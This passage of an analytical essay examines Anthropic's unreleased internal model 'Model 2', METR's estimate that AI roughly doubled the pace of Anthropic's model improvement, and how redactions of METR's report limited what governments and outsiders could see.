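In the discussion under his post, one participant thought that a series of startling products might frighten the public into supporting regulation, and that Microsoft and Google might welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Habryka expected the opposite, because two enormous companies now had a stake in moving fast, and he considered both less careful than the existing labs. Later events offer some support for each view. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain hosted the first international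 summit on AI safety and President Biden signed an executive order on AI, but his successor revoked the order in January 2025.

### Using a model without releasing it

All of these estimates assume that a withheld model has little effect until its release. This was roughly true in 2022, when a chatbot could not do much of a researcher's job, but it is no longer true.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had a model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It had no plans to release the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work, and generating data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) specifies that the data was for training AI.

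Anthropic did not describe withholding Model 2 as an act of restraint, although from outside it looks like the 2022 decision about Claude, when the company also kept its best model to itself. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to speed up other developers. Any of these is possible, but Anthropic's explanation is the most ordinary and perhaps the most likely.

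The test results support the idea that Model 2 is specialised. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. It did much better on CoBench, in which the model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve.

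| Model | Score on CoBench |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 is therefore most useful for the work that leads to the next model. Keeping it in-house does not slow Anthropic, but it stops rivals from seeing what the model can do and copying its answers, and it gives them one less reason to hurry.

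Withholding a product can slow its maker by depriving it of revenue that would have paid for computing power. In 2022 Claude was all Anthropic had to sell, so the lost revenue may have been considerable. In 2026 it was selling Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, and customers who could not buy Model 2 could buy something nearly as good. A company in that position can withhold its best model indefinitely and lose very little revenue.

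### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic wrote in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its scaling policy sets a warning line at a doubling of speed, counting only the speed-up caused by AI. Anthropic was less sure than before that it was below this line, because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests. It also wrote that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

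Anthropic was even less sure in the unpublished version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read that version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

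METR then made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results.

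METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main result as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger than it was. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

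METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate, below Anthropic's warning line. At METR's high figure of 3, the same calculation gives 2.6, well above the line. Both results would be somewhat higher if measured against the pace before AI assistance, because the old rate includes any help AI was already giving in 2024 and 2025. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the line.

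Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to the pace of the field. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computers, and it may lead nowhere. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey in its February report, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the work.

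Even so, a roughly twofold speedup means that a lab makes more progress while it withholds a model. Suppose a lab working at 1.9 times its old pace withholds a model for fifteen weeks, as long as Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. It would make as much progress as it once made in more than half a year. Its rivals and the public would see none of this until the next launch, so the overhang would grow faster than it did at the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year.

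Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That included estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved. Anthropic's stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, according to the Associated Press report that Brinsa quotes.

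The redactions may well have slowed competitors a little. A rival that knew which training changes had worked could skip the rest, and judging by the o1 example, that might save it a few weeks or months. But the redactions also kept governments from seeing how quickly the leading lab was speeding up, while Anthropic was asking those governments to help control the pace.
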